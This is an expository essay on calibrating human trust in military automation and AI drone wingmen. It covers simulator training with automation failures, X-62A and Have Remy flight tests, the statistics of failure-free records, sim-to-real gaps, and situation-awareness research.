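The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth, handled the next two correctly and gave no alarm for the thirteenth. It sounded the alarm for the fourteenth but gave a wrong diagnosis.

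| | Warning group | Practice group |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

These percentages imply very small groups, with 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11 for the first missed alarm, and 2 of 9 against 2 of 11 for the second. Even so, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first, in the same direction, less than 1% of the time.

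The practice group also checked the system more often while the aid was silent. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they clicked on about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the warning group. But students who caught the first silent fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. The practice may also have changed how attentively students read the display, which counting clicks doesn't measure.

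The warning group had almost caught up by the second missed alarm. Bahner and colleagues take this as further evidence that experiencing a failure makes people careful. That is plausible, but every student who faced the thirteenth fault had already faced the tenth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the failure at the tenth fault from that of more time on the task.

On these figures, simulator practice for 100 operators would prevent 62 misses at the first silent failure but only four at the second. So almost all of the benefit comes from letting operators meet their first failure where it does no harm. This matters a lot when the first real failure could be fatal, as it could for a pilot whose drone misses an attacker.

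### Care that did not spread

The wrong diagnosis at the end of the test misled 74% of the students, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. By then, the practice group had experienced four missed alarms, two in training and two in the test, but this had not made them more careful about the diagnoses. During the first nine faults, both groups checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses.

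Checking did make a difference to individuals. Students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the necessary readings on those earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. About a fifth of those who accepted the diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, like the students in the previous section who looked at information without taking it in.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper ran the opposite experiment in 2006, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues report that this training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them check more while the aid reported no fault. The second finding is less secure because it came from an exploratory analysis. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function they had seen fail.

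Bahner and colleagues regard this as partly good news. The students judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. Muir and Moray, by contrast, found that distrust spreads between functions of the same system. The students had some grounds for the distinction, because the aid had given them about 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the wrong one. Their only evidence that its diagnoses might be wrong was the warning, which evidently had little effect.

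Practice with one kind of failure might even make people more vulnerable to another. In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. The automation was fully reliable for some, gave wrong diagnoses for others and missed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone met both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to rely on the automation when it gave a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the automation sometimes misses faults but that its diagnoses are always right. Bahner and colleagues found no such harm, since their two groups accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often.

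They advise including failures of every automated function in training. Suppose a pilot trains with a simulated drone that sometimes misses aircraft but always correctly identifies the ones it finds. The pilot may learn to search for missed aircraft but still accept a report that an airliner is a bomber.

Other parts of the training may matter as much as the failures. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, only 20.4% of those who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% here. Both groups had heard a warning, but Reichenbach's participants had to pass a 45-minute test in dealing with faults by hand before the experiment. Someone who can diagnose faults unaided should find it easier to check the aid's diagnosis. The experiments differed in other ways, such as how much of the repair the aid carried out, so the comparison is only suggestive.

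### Letting pilots find the fault themselves

A simulator can also teach an operator how a machine fails. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (2024), van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology trained 45 general aviation pilots (who fly outside the airlines and the military) in a moving simulator. The pilots were qualified to fly on instruments but knew little about autopilot functions.

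Each pilot met five failures over two hours, such as a blocked pitot tube, the sensor used to measure airspeed. They flew each scenario twice. The researchers divided them into three groups of 15, which differed only in the first attempt:

- The instructed group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond.
- The unguided group had to work it out alone.
- The guided group also had to work it out, but received two hints. One hint asked whether they could find out which heading they were flying.

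Everyone then learned the answer and practised it on the second attempt.

In the test, the pilots flew six scenarios, each with a failure. Four of the failures were new and two were repeats from training. The guided group diagnosed 74.3% of the failures correctly, compared with 51.4% for the unguided group and 48.6% for the instructed group. (The medians that the researchers give are all in sevenths, although they describe six scenarios, so the scoring is not entirely clear.)

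The unguided group, who worked alone, were significantly faster than the instructed group at finding the most capable autopilot setting that still worked. The guided group were also faster, but their advantage just missed significance. The unguided pilots did not get better at saying what was wrong, perhaps because some never found the principle the exercise was supposed to teach.

The difference between the groups would not have shown up in a written exam. The median score on ten multiple-choice questions about the autopilot was seven in the guided and instructed groups and six in the unguided group, and the scores did not differ significantly.

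The pilots diagnosed new failures about as well as the ones they had practised. This can be reconciled with Bahner and colleagues' result because the two kinds of training taught different things. The students learned that an alarm could fail to sound, which in Lee and See's terms is evidence about performance. The pilots gained evidence about process by learning which autopilot settings depend on which sensors. Someone who knows that can work out the effects of a sensor failure they have never seen.

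The two tests also measured different abilities. The pilots had just spent two hours on failures and then met one on every test flight, so they had good reason to expect another. Van Leeuwen and colleagues showed that guided practice helps pilots understand a failure, but they did not test whether it would keep a pilot watchful through hundreds of flights on which the autopilot works.

### Preparing drivers

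Drivers usually have to learn their car's automation without an instructor, and it can surprise them even when it works properly. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, gives the example of antilock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking. A 1997 study by Farmer and colleagues found that drivers unfamiliar with these brakes did not get the full safety benefit. The brakes' behavior surprised some drivers, who accidentally kept them from working as intended, causing crashes or making crashes worse.

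The easiest remedy is to tell drivers what the system can and cannot do. In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues introduced the concept of "informed safety" for automated vehicles. They start from the idea that what drivers are told about the system influences their trust in it.

There is evidence that knowing a system's limits beforehand makes trust less fragile. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites work by Khastgir and colleagues, among others, as showing that drivers and other operators with this knowledge may report largely unchanged trust after the system makes an error. This makes sense, because people learn little from an error they expected. If a driver already knows that a car's camera works badly in low sun, a failure in low sun is no reason to trust it less at noon.

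But a stable trust rating doesn't show that a driver is careful, because a driver who had heard about the camera and forgotten would give an equally stable rating. Researchers also have to watch what drivers do as the sun goes down.

Miller proposes a similar study. One group of drivers would train in a simulator on routine situations only, and another would also meet extreme ones, such as ice, fog and obstacles in the road. The training would include cases where the automation misses a hazard and cases where it reacts to one that isn't there. Both groups would then face routine and extreme situations, some of them new. Miller would compare the drivers' stated trust with how they drive, and ask them to explain how the system works to see whether their understanding matches its design. He expects the wider training to improve all of these, but the paper has no results.

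### How long does it last?

Miller would wait about a month before testing the drivers, to give them time to forget. Most of the evidence covers much shorter periods. Bahner and colleagues tested their students in the same session as the training with the aid. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested their pilots on the same day, and acknowledge this as a limitation.

In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the extra checking after an early failure lasted for the full two hours, even as trust recovered. A second failure at the end lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

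During training, the 45 people who returned after a week had formed different levels of trust, depending on which automation they had used. Those differences disappeared during the three-hour test. The effect of training may have worn off, or three hours with the same failures may have brought everyone to a similar level of trust. This is also weak evidence about whether they checked less, since people can regain their trust and still keep checking.

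Two hours or a week is short compared with the years a pilot may wait for a drone's first serious error. If the effect fades, squadrons will have to repeat the training, as they do for other emergencies.

### Which failures, and how many?

Trainers have to make failures more common in the simulator than they are in real operation. If a drone sends one report a minute and 99.9% of its reports are right, a pilot will wait almost 17 hours, on average, for a wrong one. No squadron will spend that much simulator time on one lesson. Bahner and colleagues had an automated aid miss two faults in ten, so trainees could meet failures within an hour.

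Operators may mistake the simulator's failure rate for the real one. With the costs used earlier, checking a report from a machine that is right only 80% of the time saves 180 units on average and costs 10, so the operator should check everything. But if the training led an operator to keep checking everything when the machine is right 99.5% of the time, it would have taught disuse, at a net loss of 5.5 units per report.

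*The more you know* (2019) describes how drivers who distrust automated driving keep control even though the automation could drive more safely. Simulated false alarms need particular care because Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

One sensible precaution is to use few failures. A single wrong diagnosis was enough to keep Reichenbach and colleagues' students checking nearly everything, so ten more may add little. Another precaution is to tell operators the machine's real error rate after they have practised, since they can learn what to look for from a simulated failure but not how often to look. Bahner and colleagues did not test this combination, and the results from their warning group suggest that people may not act on what they are told.

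Trainers should also include failures that are hard to notice. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had learned from earlier GPS failures to expect an alarm, and they would have learned the same from a simulator that always signalled a failure. But operators learn nothing from a failure they don't notice unless someone points it out afterwards. If a simulated drone fails to detect an aircraft and nobody tells the pilot, the pilot will remember an uneventful patrol and may trust the drone more.

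Miller's plan also includes events in which the automation does something surprising but correct, such as braking for a hazard the driver has not seen. A driver who has experienced only the automation's errors may resist such an action, as some drivers resisted their antilock brakes.

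## How far does trust earned in simulation hold in real operation?

Simulators let pilots practise with a drone far more often than real flying does. According to NAVAIR, pilots can fly more sorties in a week in the Joint Simulation Environment than in a year on open-air ranges. F-35 pilots have directed several CCAs by tablet there. Instructors can also produce rare events on demand, such as a mass attack or a drone whose radar fails, and a pilot can believe a wrong report without anyone being killed.

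Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, argued in July 2026 that people have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time", both in the field and in simulations, according to Military Times. He thinks simulations with a person in the cockpit are the best way to learn to use collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), because pilots can complete more trials. He also said that the side with CCAs was winning these simulated battles easily, without losing any crewed fighters.

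Kendall has a stake in the programme, since he made drone wingmen a top priority as secretary (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). A pilot about to rely on a CCA also needs to know how often it will find and miss targets, and Kendall's simulated victories are evidence about real CCAs only if the simulated drones do so about as often as the real ones will.

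### From a virtual dogfight to a real drone

The Air Combat Evolution programme, which measured pilots' trust in the L-29, also took AI pilots from simulation to flight. In August 2020, it held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an AI agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event. Javorsek, who ran the programme, said the trials were meant to increase trust in AI whoever won. But Aviation Today (2020) reported that the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in combat. The pilot could learn how well the AI fought with that information, but not how it would fight with real sensors.

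AI agents from the programme first flew a real aircraft in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot aboard. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation results.

In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights, so they could learn that it flew safely close to another aircraft. It is harder for outsiders to judge how well the AI fought, because officials withheld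 the win–loss record, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

In late 2025, the Air Force's Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to test whether AI agents trained to evade missiles would behave in flight as they had in simulation. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents for the project, called Have Remy, and ran them through simple simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within that range. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, where student test pilots sat in the cockpit and watched them perform the manoeuvres planned for the real flights.

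At least five agents then flew the X-62A over about six flights. The crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent flew until the jet dodged a virtual missile, was hit by it or exceeded a safety limit.

Of all these tests, pilots probably learned the most about the machine from Have Remy, because they could compare what they had watched in the simulator with what happened in the air. The agents mostly behaved as expected. But one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, where a pilot would bank left and pull. The crew floated out of their seats. A ground simulator can show the manoeuvre but can't reproduce the feeling of floating.

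The participants agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. They did not set out to measure how often the agents would save the aircraft, and some scenarios made evasion impossible. These limits qualify a Lockheed Martin executive's claim, reported by Defense One (2026), that the jet had responded in a way that would "keep the pilot alive".

By August 2026, an agent flying the X-62A no longer needed perfect information and intercepted a live target using targeting data from a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the aircraft made 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. In Sweden, agents trained over millions of simulated flight hours have also flown Saab's Gripen E fighter in trials of long-range combat, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*.

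The drones have also begun to fly with crewed fighters. In February 2026, an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20, a drone standing in for a CCA, to fly combat patrols and take on simulated threats, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). In July, the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an inert missile at a simulated target. The F-22 flight with a YFQ-44A followed in October. On the F-22 flights, a pilot could learn that the drone followed orders and how much work it took to give them. With one drone and a few tasks, the pilot could learn little about how often the drone would miss an enemy aircraft.

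All these flights were demonstrations or engineering tests. The announcements don't report how much the pilots trusted the machine before and after, or whether they checked it less. The L-29 experiments measured trust in flight and the study of 13 fighter pilots measured it in a simulator, but they used different machines and tasks, so comparing their results can't show whether trust carries over from simulation to flight. A simulator exercise in January 2023 examined how well pilots and AI agents were aligned, and DARPA planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A to study trust calibration.

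### What does a clean record prove?

A machine that has never failed may still have a high failure rate if it has had few trials. Let *q* be the chance that it fails on any one trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that the record reasonably allows is the value of *q* that makes this probability 5%. For a large number of trials, it is close to 3/*n*, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

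| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Heron's agent won all five of its dogfights, but an agent with a 45% chance of losing each one would still have a 5% chance of winning all five. The X-62A team made 21 test flights in less than a year, from installing the first AI agents to flying the dogfights. Even if none of those flights had a failure, by the same standard they would rule out only failure rates above 13% per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, so the flights didn't all test the same system.

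Fortune (2024) reported that after an hour's ride in the X-62A in 2024, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust its AI to decide whether to launch weapons. If the flight counts as one trial, the absence of a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Kendall presumably also knew the results of earlier tests. But the flight showed him how well the AI manoeuvred, which is a different skill from deciding whom to shoot at.

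Simulation can produce a much longer record. Kendall recalled that the X-62A's testers would collect data in flight, then run a million simulations overnight to adjust the software before flying again the next day. A million clean trials would support a failure rate of 0.0003%. But only runs of the finished software count as trials, so the runs used to adjust it don't count. The trials also have to differ. If the software always does the same thing in the same situation, running one scenario a thousand times proves no more than running it once.

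A pilot's own experience with a drone will usually be limited. Thirty simulated missions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. A pilot who trusts the drone more than that has to rely on what others have found and on knowing how it works.

### Situations the simulator leaves out

A clean record in simulation limits the likely failure rate only for situations like those simulated. Suppose a drone completes 30,000 simulated trials without a failure, which would seem to support a failure rate of at most 0.01%. The simulated sea is always calm, but 2% of the situations the drone will face involve rough water. If it misses a third of the aircraft in those conditions, its real failure rate will be at least 0.67%, which is 67 times as high.

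More simulation won't solve this. Let *m* be the share of real situations missing from the simulator. Since nobody has seen the machine in those situations, it might fail in all of them, and the real failure rate could be as high as

(1 − *m*) × 3/*n* + *m*

If *m* is 2%, this comes to 2.01% after 30,000 clean simulated trials, and it stays above 2% however many more the machine completes. Just 150 clean flights in the full range of real conditions would support the same 2%. In practice nobody knows *m*, which is a reason to test in real flight even when the simulated record is perfect.

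*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose simulator can't represent emergency vehicles. When the car meets one on a real road, it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. Its confidence doesn't help the operator, because the software can't detect that anything is missing.

The gap between simulated and real performance can be very large. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation scored below 0.03 in each of two systems with real-world elements, on a scale where 1 is human-level performance. Agents trained in those two systems scored about 0.65 and 0.49. The Have Remy agents transferred what they had learned much better, perhaps because their training varied so much and because Lockheed Martin had a detailed simulator of the aircraft. A low-cost benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how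 a fighter will perform, but this one shows that an agent that succeeds in simulation can fail almost completely outside it.

Military testers find such gaps too. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says that realistic tests "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes".

One of these failures may also destroy a pilot's trust in the simulator. In the Beta model described earlier, a pilot who starts with totals of 2 and 2 and sees 100 simulated successes will have trust of 0.98, if every success and failure has a weight of 1. One failure in flight would lower this only to 0.97. But if the pilot decides that the simulator was wrong and ignores everything learned there, trust will fall to 0.40. Kendall has a similar worry about the Air Force, that it will use early setbacks at Red Flag, its main air combat exercise, as an excuse to "retreat". Whether a retreat would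 be justified depends on the cause of the failure. A radar that can't cope with waves, for example, would be a reason to doubt every simulated patrol over the sea.

### Trust without danger

Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but a pilot in a simulator has little to lose. *From Driver to Supervisor* (2023), a study of drivers supervising automation, cites earlier work showing that people in simulators know they are safe, which affects their sense of risk and their behaviour. The study also found that a brain signal used to study attention gave different results on a test track than in a simulator. A test track is also fairly safe, though, so the difference may have come from the car's motion rather than from danger.

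Studies that measured trust in both settings found similar ratings. *Portobello* (2024) ran the same study of simulated autonomous driving in a laboratory and on the road. Participants felt safer in the laboratory (4.58 compared with 4.16) but trusted the automation slightly less there (3.52 compared with 3.71). The difference in trust is small compared with the variation between individual ratings, which was typically about 1 point. It may also not reflect trust in automation, because a researcher was driving the car on the road and one participant admitted forgetting to pretend that the driver was an AI.

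Strauch, Mühl and colleagues (2019), in *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*, recorded passengers' trust ratings and where they looked. Each passenger rode once with a human driver and once in an autonomous car. Trust ratings were comparable in real traffic and in a simulator, but the gaze data showed a difference that the ratings didn't. Passengers looked at the road, the steering wheel and other places relevant to safety more often when the car drove itself, but only in real traffic.

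That result suggests people are more careful when the danger is real. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a mock fire at Georgia Tech that suggests the opposite. In the experiment, 42 volunteers followed a guide robot to a room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room or appeared to break down. Researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building. All the volunteers followed it instead of leaving by the marked exit they had come in through. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

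These findings may not conflict. A passenger with nothing else to do can respond to danger by watching the road, while someone in a smoky building has to decide quickly and may welcome an instruction. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. A pilot under attack is more like the person in the smoky building, so a squadron that sees its pilots question a drone sensibly in a simulator shouldn't assume they will do the same in combat.

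### When pilot and machine learn in the same simulator

An operator's checks are useful because the operator can notice things the machine misses. This is less likely if both learned the job in the same simulator. For example, if the simulated sea is always calm, a drone trained there may never learn to distinguish aircraft from waves, and a pilot who practised there will never have seen the drone confuse them.

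Suppose a drone makes 50 errors in 1,000 reports and the pilot's checks catch 90% of them, so five get through. If half of the errors instead come from something the simulator left out, and the pilot catches none of those, about 28 get through. That is more than five times as many, although the drone makes the same number of errors. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS alarm had a similar weakness, because the two positions it compared shared the same error.

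This is an argument about how errors combine, and no experiment on pilots confirms how large the effect is. But *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* supports part of it. Its method for finding a machine's blind spots requires some feedback from a source that knows the right action in the real world, which a person who knows only the simulator can't provide. Squadrons should therefore have people with experience of real operations write some of the scenarios, and use recordings from real flights where they have them.

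### Software that changes after the practice

A pilot learns where a particular version of the drone makes mistakes, and then engineers replace that version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update can reduce a team's performance even if it makes the AI more accurate overall. Its example is a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI gives trustworthy advice about elderly patients. If an update introduces errors for those patients, the doctor will accept them.

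The same thing could happen with a drone that makes half of its reports in clear air and half in cloud. The pilot has learned that the drone makes all its mistakes in cloud, and so checks only the cloud reports and catches 90% of the errors. The table shows what happens over 1,000 reports if an update makes the drone more accurate in cloud but slightly less accurate in clear air.

| | Before the update | After the update |
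|---|---|---|
| Drone's errors in clear air | 0 | 30 |
| Drone's errors in cloud | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the pilot fails to catch | 10 | 31 |

The drone makes 60% fewer errors, but the pilot misses three times as many. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* proposes adding a term to the training objective to make the machine more compatible with what users have learned. Developers may have to give up some accuracy in exchange.

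Software updates have broken functions in the Pentagon's crewed fighters. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that testers wrote 17 deficiency reports against one version of the F-35's software in the 2025 fiscal year, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions.

Simulators also have to be updated as the aircraft changes. Dedicated operational testing of that F-35 software began in September 2025, but the Pentagon did not plan to accredit the matching model in the Joint Simulation Environment until early in fiscal 2027, at least a year later. Accreditation is the formal decision that a simulation is good enough for a given use. Until a simulator matches the current aircraft, pilots can become very familiar with faults that the real aircraft no longer has and remain unaware of new ones.

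### Adding reality in stages

Armed forces can reduce all these problems, and they don't use the simulator as a substitute for flying. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, describes the Joint Simulation Environment as a supplement to open-air testing. The X-62A team moved from virtual opponents to defensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose encounters, which let it look for failures while the safety pilot could still correct them. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot whose report Losey describes, wants operators to help develop drone wingmen from an early stage and to get the tools to understand how the drones should perform. This would give pilots evidence about process as well as performance, though pilots who help to build a machine may also become attached to it.

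*Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones* (Hunter, 2022) describes training in which pilots fly real aircraft against virtual opponents. Have Remy used this method for its missiles. The forces on the crew and the aircraft's aerodynamics were real, but no missile could hit them. The method is less useful for testing sensors, because a computer supplies the virtual missile's position and no radar has to find it. The X-62A's intercepts did test sensing, because the aircraft used a real sensor against a live target.

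Engineers can also compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. An official on the X-62A team told the Air Force Research Laboratory that flying the agents was critical for this purpose. In Have Remy, algorithms monitored how closely the agents reproduced their simulated performance, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). Engineers could recreate an agent's real behaviour in the simulator and send an update to the aircraft within hours. This helps improve both the agent and the simulator, but it covers only the conditions in which somebody has flown. Pilots may also struggle to keep track of versions that change so quickly. After each update, engineers should rerun the old scenarios and tell pilots which kinds of mistakes have changed.

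Virtual opponents would also let researchers test directly whether trust carries over. Researchers could show the same pilots the same virtual aircraft in a simulator and then in flight, using the same version of the drone's software. They could arrange for the drone to miss some of the aircraft, so they would know in both settings which reports were wrong. If pilots gave the drone the same trust ratings but checked it less in the air, squadrons would know that a good result in the simulator does not guarantee careful supervision in flight.

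## What must the operator know to supervise the machine?

A pilot who decides to check a drone still has to know what to look for. Most researchers start from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, with its three levels of perception, understanding and projection.

Endsley treats awareness as knowledge that an operator has before making a decision. A pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly, or understand very little and choose well by luck. The pilot's goals direct attention to some facts over others. The pilot also needs a mental model, a working idea of how something behaves, to understand what those facts mean. The levels of awareness need not come in order. For example, a pilot who expects a drone to run short of fuel will look at its fuel gauge sooner.

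### The sky and the machine

The operator of an autonomous system has to keep track of the outside situation and of the machine itself. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, make a similar distinction between the state of the automation and the state of the system it controls. Here is how the three levels might apply to the drone in the north:

| | Outside situation | Drone |
|---|---|---|
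| Perceiving | Two fast aircraft are approaching | Fuel is at 30% |
| Understanding | They are heading for a friendly tanker aircraft | It needs nearly all of that to get home |
| Projecting | They will reach the tanker in six minutes | It will turn back in four minutes |

The pilot needs to know about both the approaching aircraft and the drone's fuel to see that the drone will leave two minutes too early. A pilot who knew only about the aircraft might count on the drone to keep tracking them, and one who knew only about the fuel might see no harm in letting it go home.

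Operators can also misunderstand what they have told a machine to do. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 people. SA Technologies lists the crash as a possible mode error, in which the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses only about 880 feet per minute.

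Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey's *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* uses a framework that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 to apply the three levels to a machine. The operator should know what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

### Working out the list

Endsley uses goal-directed task analysis to decide what an operator needs to know. An analyst asks experienced operators about their goals, then about the decisions each goal requires, and then about what they must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision. The analyst doesn't start from the existing displays, because these may leave out something the operator needs.

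Suppose a pilot's goal is to keep the northern sector covered by a drone. One decision is whether to leave the current drone there or send another. To decide, the pilot needs to perceive the drone's fuel and position, understand whether it can get home, and project when it will have to leave.

An analysis of the pilot's other decisions might produce a list like this:

| What the pilot needs to know about the drone | A decision it affects |
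|---|---|
| Its mode, such as searching or following | Is it doing the job I gave it? |
| Its goal | Should I change its orders? |
| Its limits | Can I believe its silence over a rough sea? |
| Its health, including faults and fuel | Should I replace it? |
| Its next action | Should I stop it? |
| The time left to intervene | Can I finish another task first? |
| How to take over | Can I redirect it, or must I do the job another way? |

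The method also shows what to leave out. The pilot doesn't need the drone's engine temperature if no decision depends on it, only a warning if the engine is unlikely to last the mission.

The list depends on what the experts can describe, and they may leave out cues they use without thinking, such as the boiler sounds that Zuboff's plant operator missed after computers arrived. The method is also harder to apply to CCAs, because no pilot has years of experience directing them. An analyst would have to interview pilots who have directed them in simulators, then revise the list as pilots fly with the real aircraft.

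### Which level fails most often?

Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reproduces Endsley's classification of the awareness problems in 14 aviation accidents. Twelve of the accidents involved a failure to perceive something, seven a failure to understand and two a failure to project. (Some involved more than one. When one aircraft ran out of fuel, there were failures at all three levels.)

A later study by Jones and Endsley covered 143 incidents reported to a US aviation safety database. The largest problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the pilot. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew were checking whether the nose wheel was down and didn't notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude.

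These counts probably understate failures at the higher levels. Investigators can often establish that a crew missed a warning, but it is harder to find out what the crew expected to happen next. Also, people who miss a fact are counted only for missing it, even if they would have misunderstood it.

### Out of the loop

An operator who leaves decisions to a machine may be slow to take over when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Gawron quotes four consequences from a 1997 paper by Kaber and Endsley: operators fail to notice changes, trust the computer too much, lose situation awareness and lose their manual skills.

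Passivity, like complacency, can cause a loss of awareness. An operator who watches a machine make a decision can see the relevant facts without connecting them, because watching doesn't require working through the reasons as making the decision would.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants choose routes in a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system (software that applies rules taken from human experts), from none to full automation. Then the system failed and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help, and had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the facts about as well but understood them less. The problem was less severe among participants who had kept some control over the decisions.

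Operators' poor understanding suggests that they may need to do some of the thinking themselves, but doing part of the job doesn't always help in normal operation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested 30 people on a control task, with the work divided between person and machine in various ways. Performance benefited most when the machine carried out the chosen actions, but people who had left those actions to the machine recovered less well when it failed.

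In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley calls the general problem the "automation conundrum". As a machine becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operator becomes less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over.

A more reliable machine can still be safer even if its operator gets less practice at handling failures. Suppose one drone fails on 100 missions in 10,000 and its pilot recovers from 80% of the failures, leaving 20 losses. A more reliable drone fails on only ten missions in 10,000, but its pilot is out of practice and recovers from only 30% of the failures, leaving seven losses. Anyone who assumed that the second pilot would also recover from 80% would expect only two.

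### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and counted automation as greater if it did more of the work at one stage of a task or took over a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

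They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If performance improves with every increase in automation, tau is 1. If one pair is reversed, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Tied ranks require a small adjustment.

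| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve performance in normal operation and worsen recovery from a breakdown. The result for workload just missed statistical significance. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

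The trade-off appeared stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped choose an action, with a tau of +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that if recovery is a serious concern, people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions. For instance, a drone might alert a pilot that two aircraft are approaching the tanker but let the pilot decide how to intercept them.

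This advice is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to come from only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, both from Manzey's group in Berlin. Most of the 18 experiments used students, although results from the few with experts did not appear to differ. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such findings can predict what happens in complex workplaces.

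### Measuring awareness by stopping the simulator

New military systems are often required to maintain or improve situational awareness, but operational testers have no single standard way to measure it, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023).

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulator at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions about the situation. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's records, or against an expert's judgement if the records don't contain the answer.

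One freeze during a drone mission might go like this:

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Pilot's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | How much fuel does the northern drone have? | 30% | 33% | Right, if the experimenter allows an error of 5 points |
| Understanding | Can it search for another ten minutes and still get home? | No | No | Right |
| Projecting | Which of the four sectors will be unwatched first? | North | East | Wrong |

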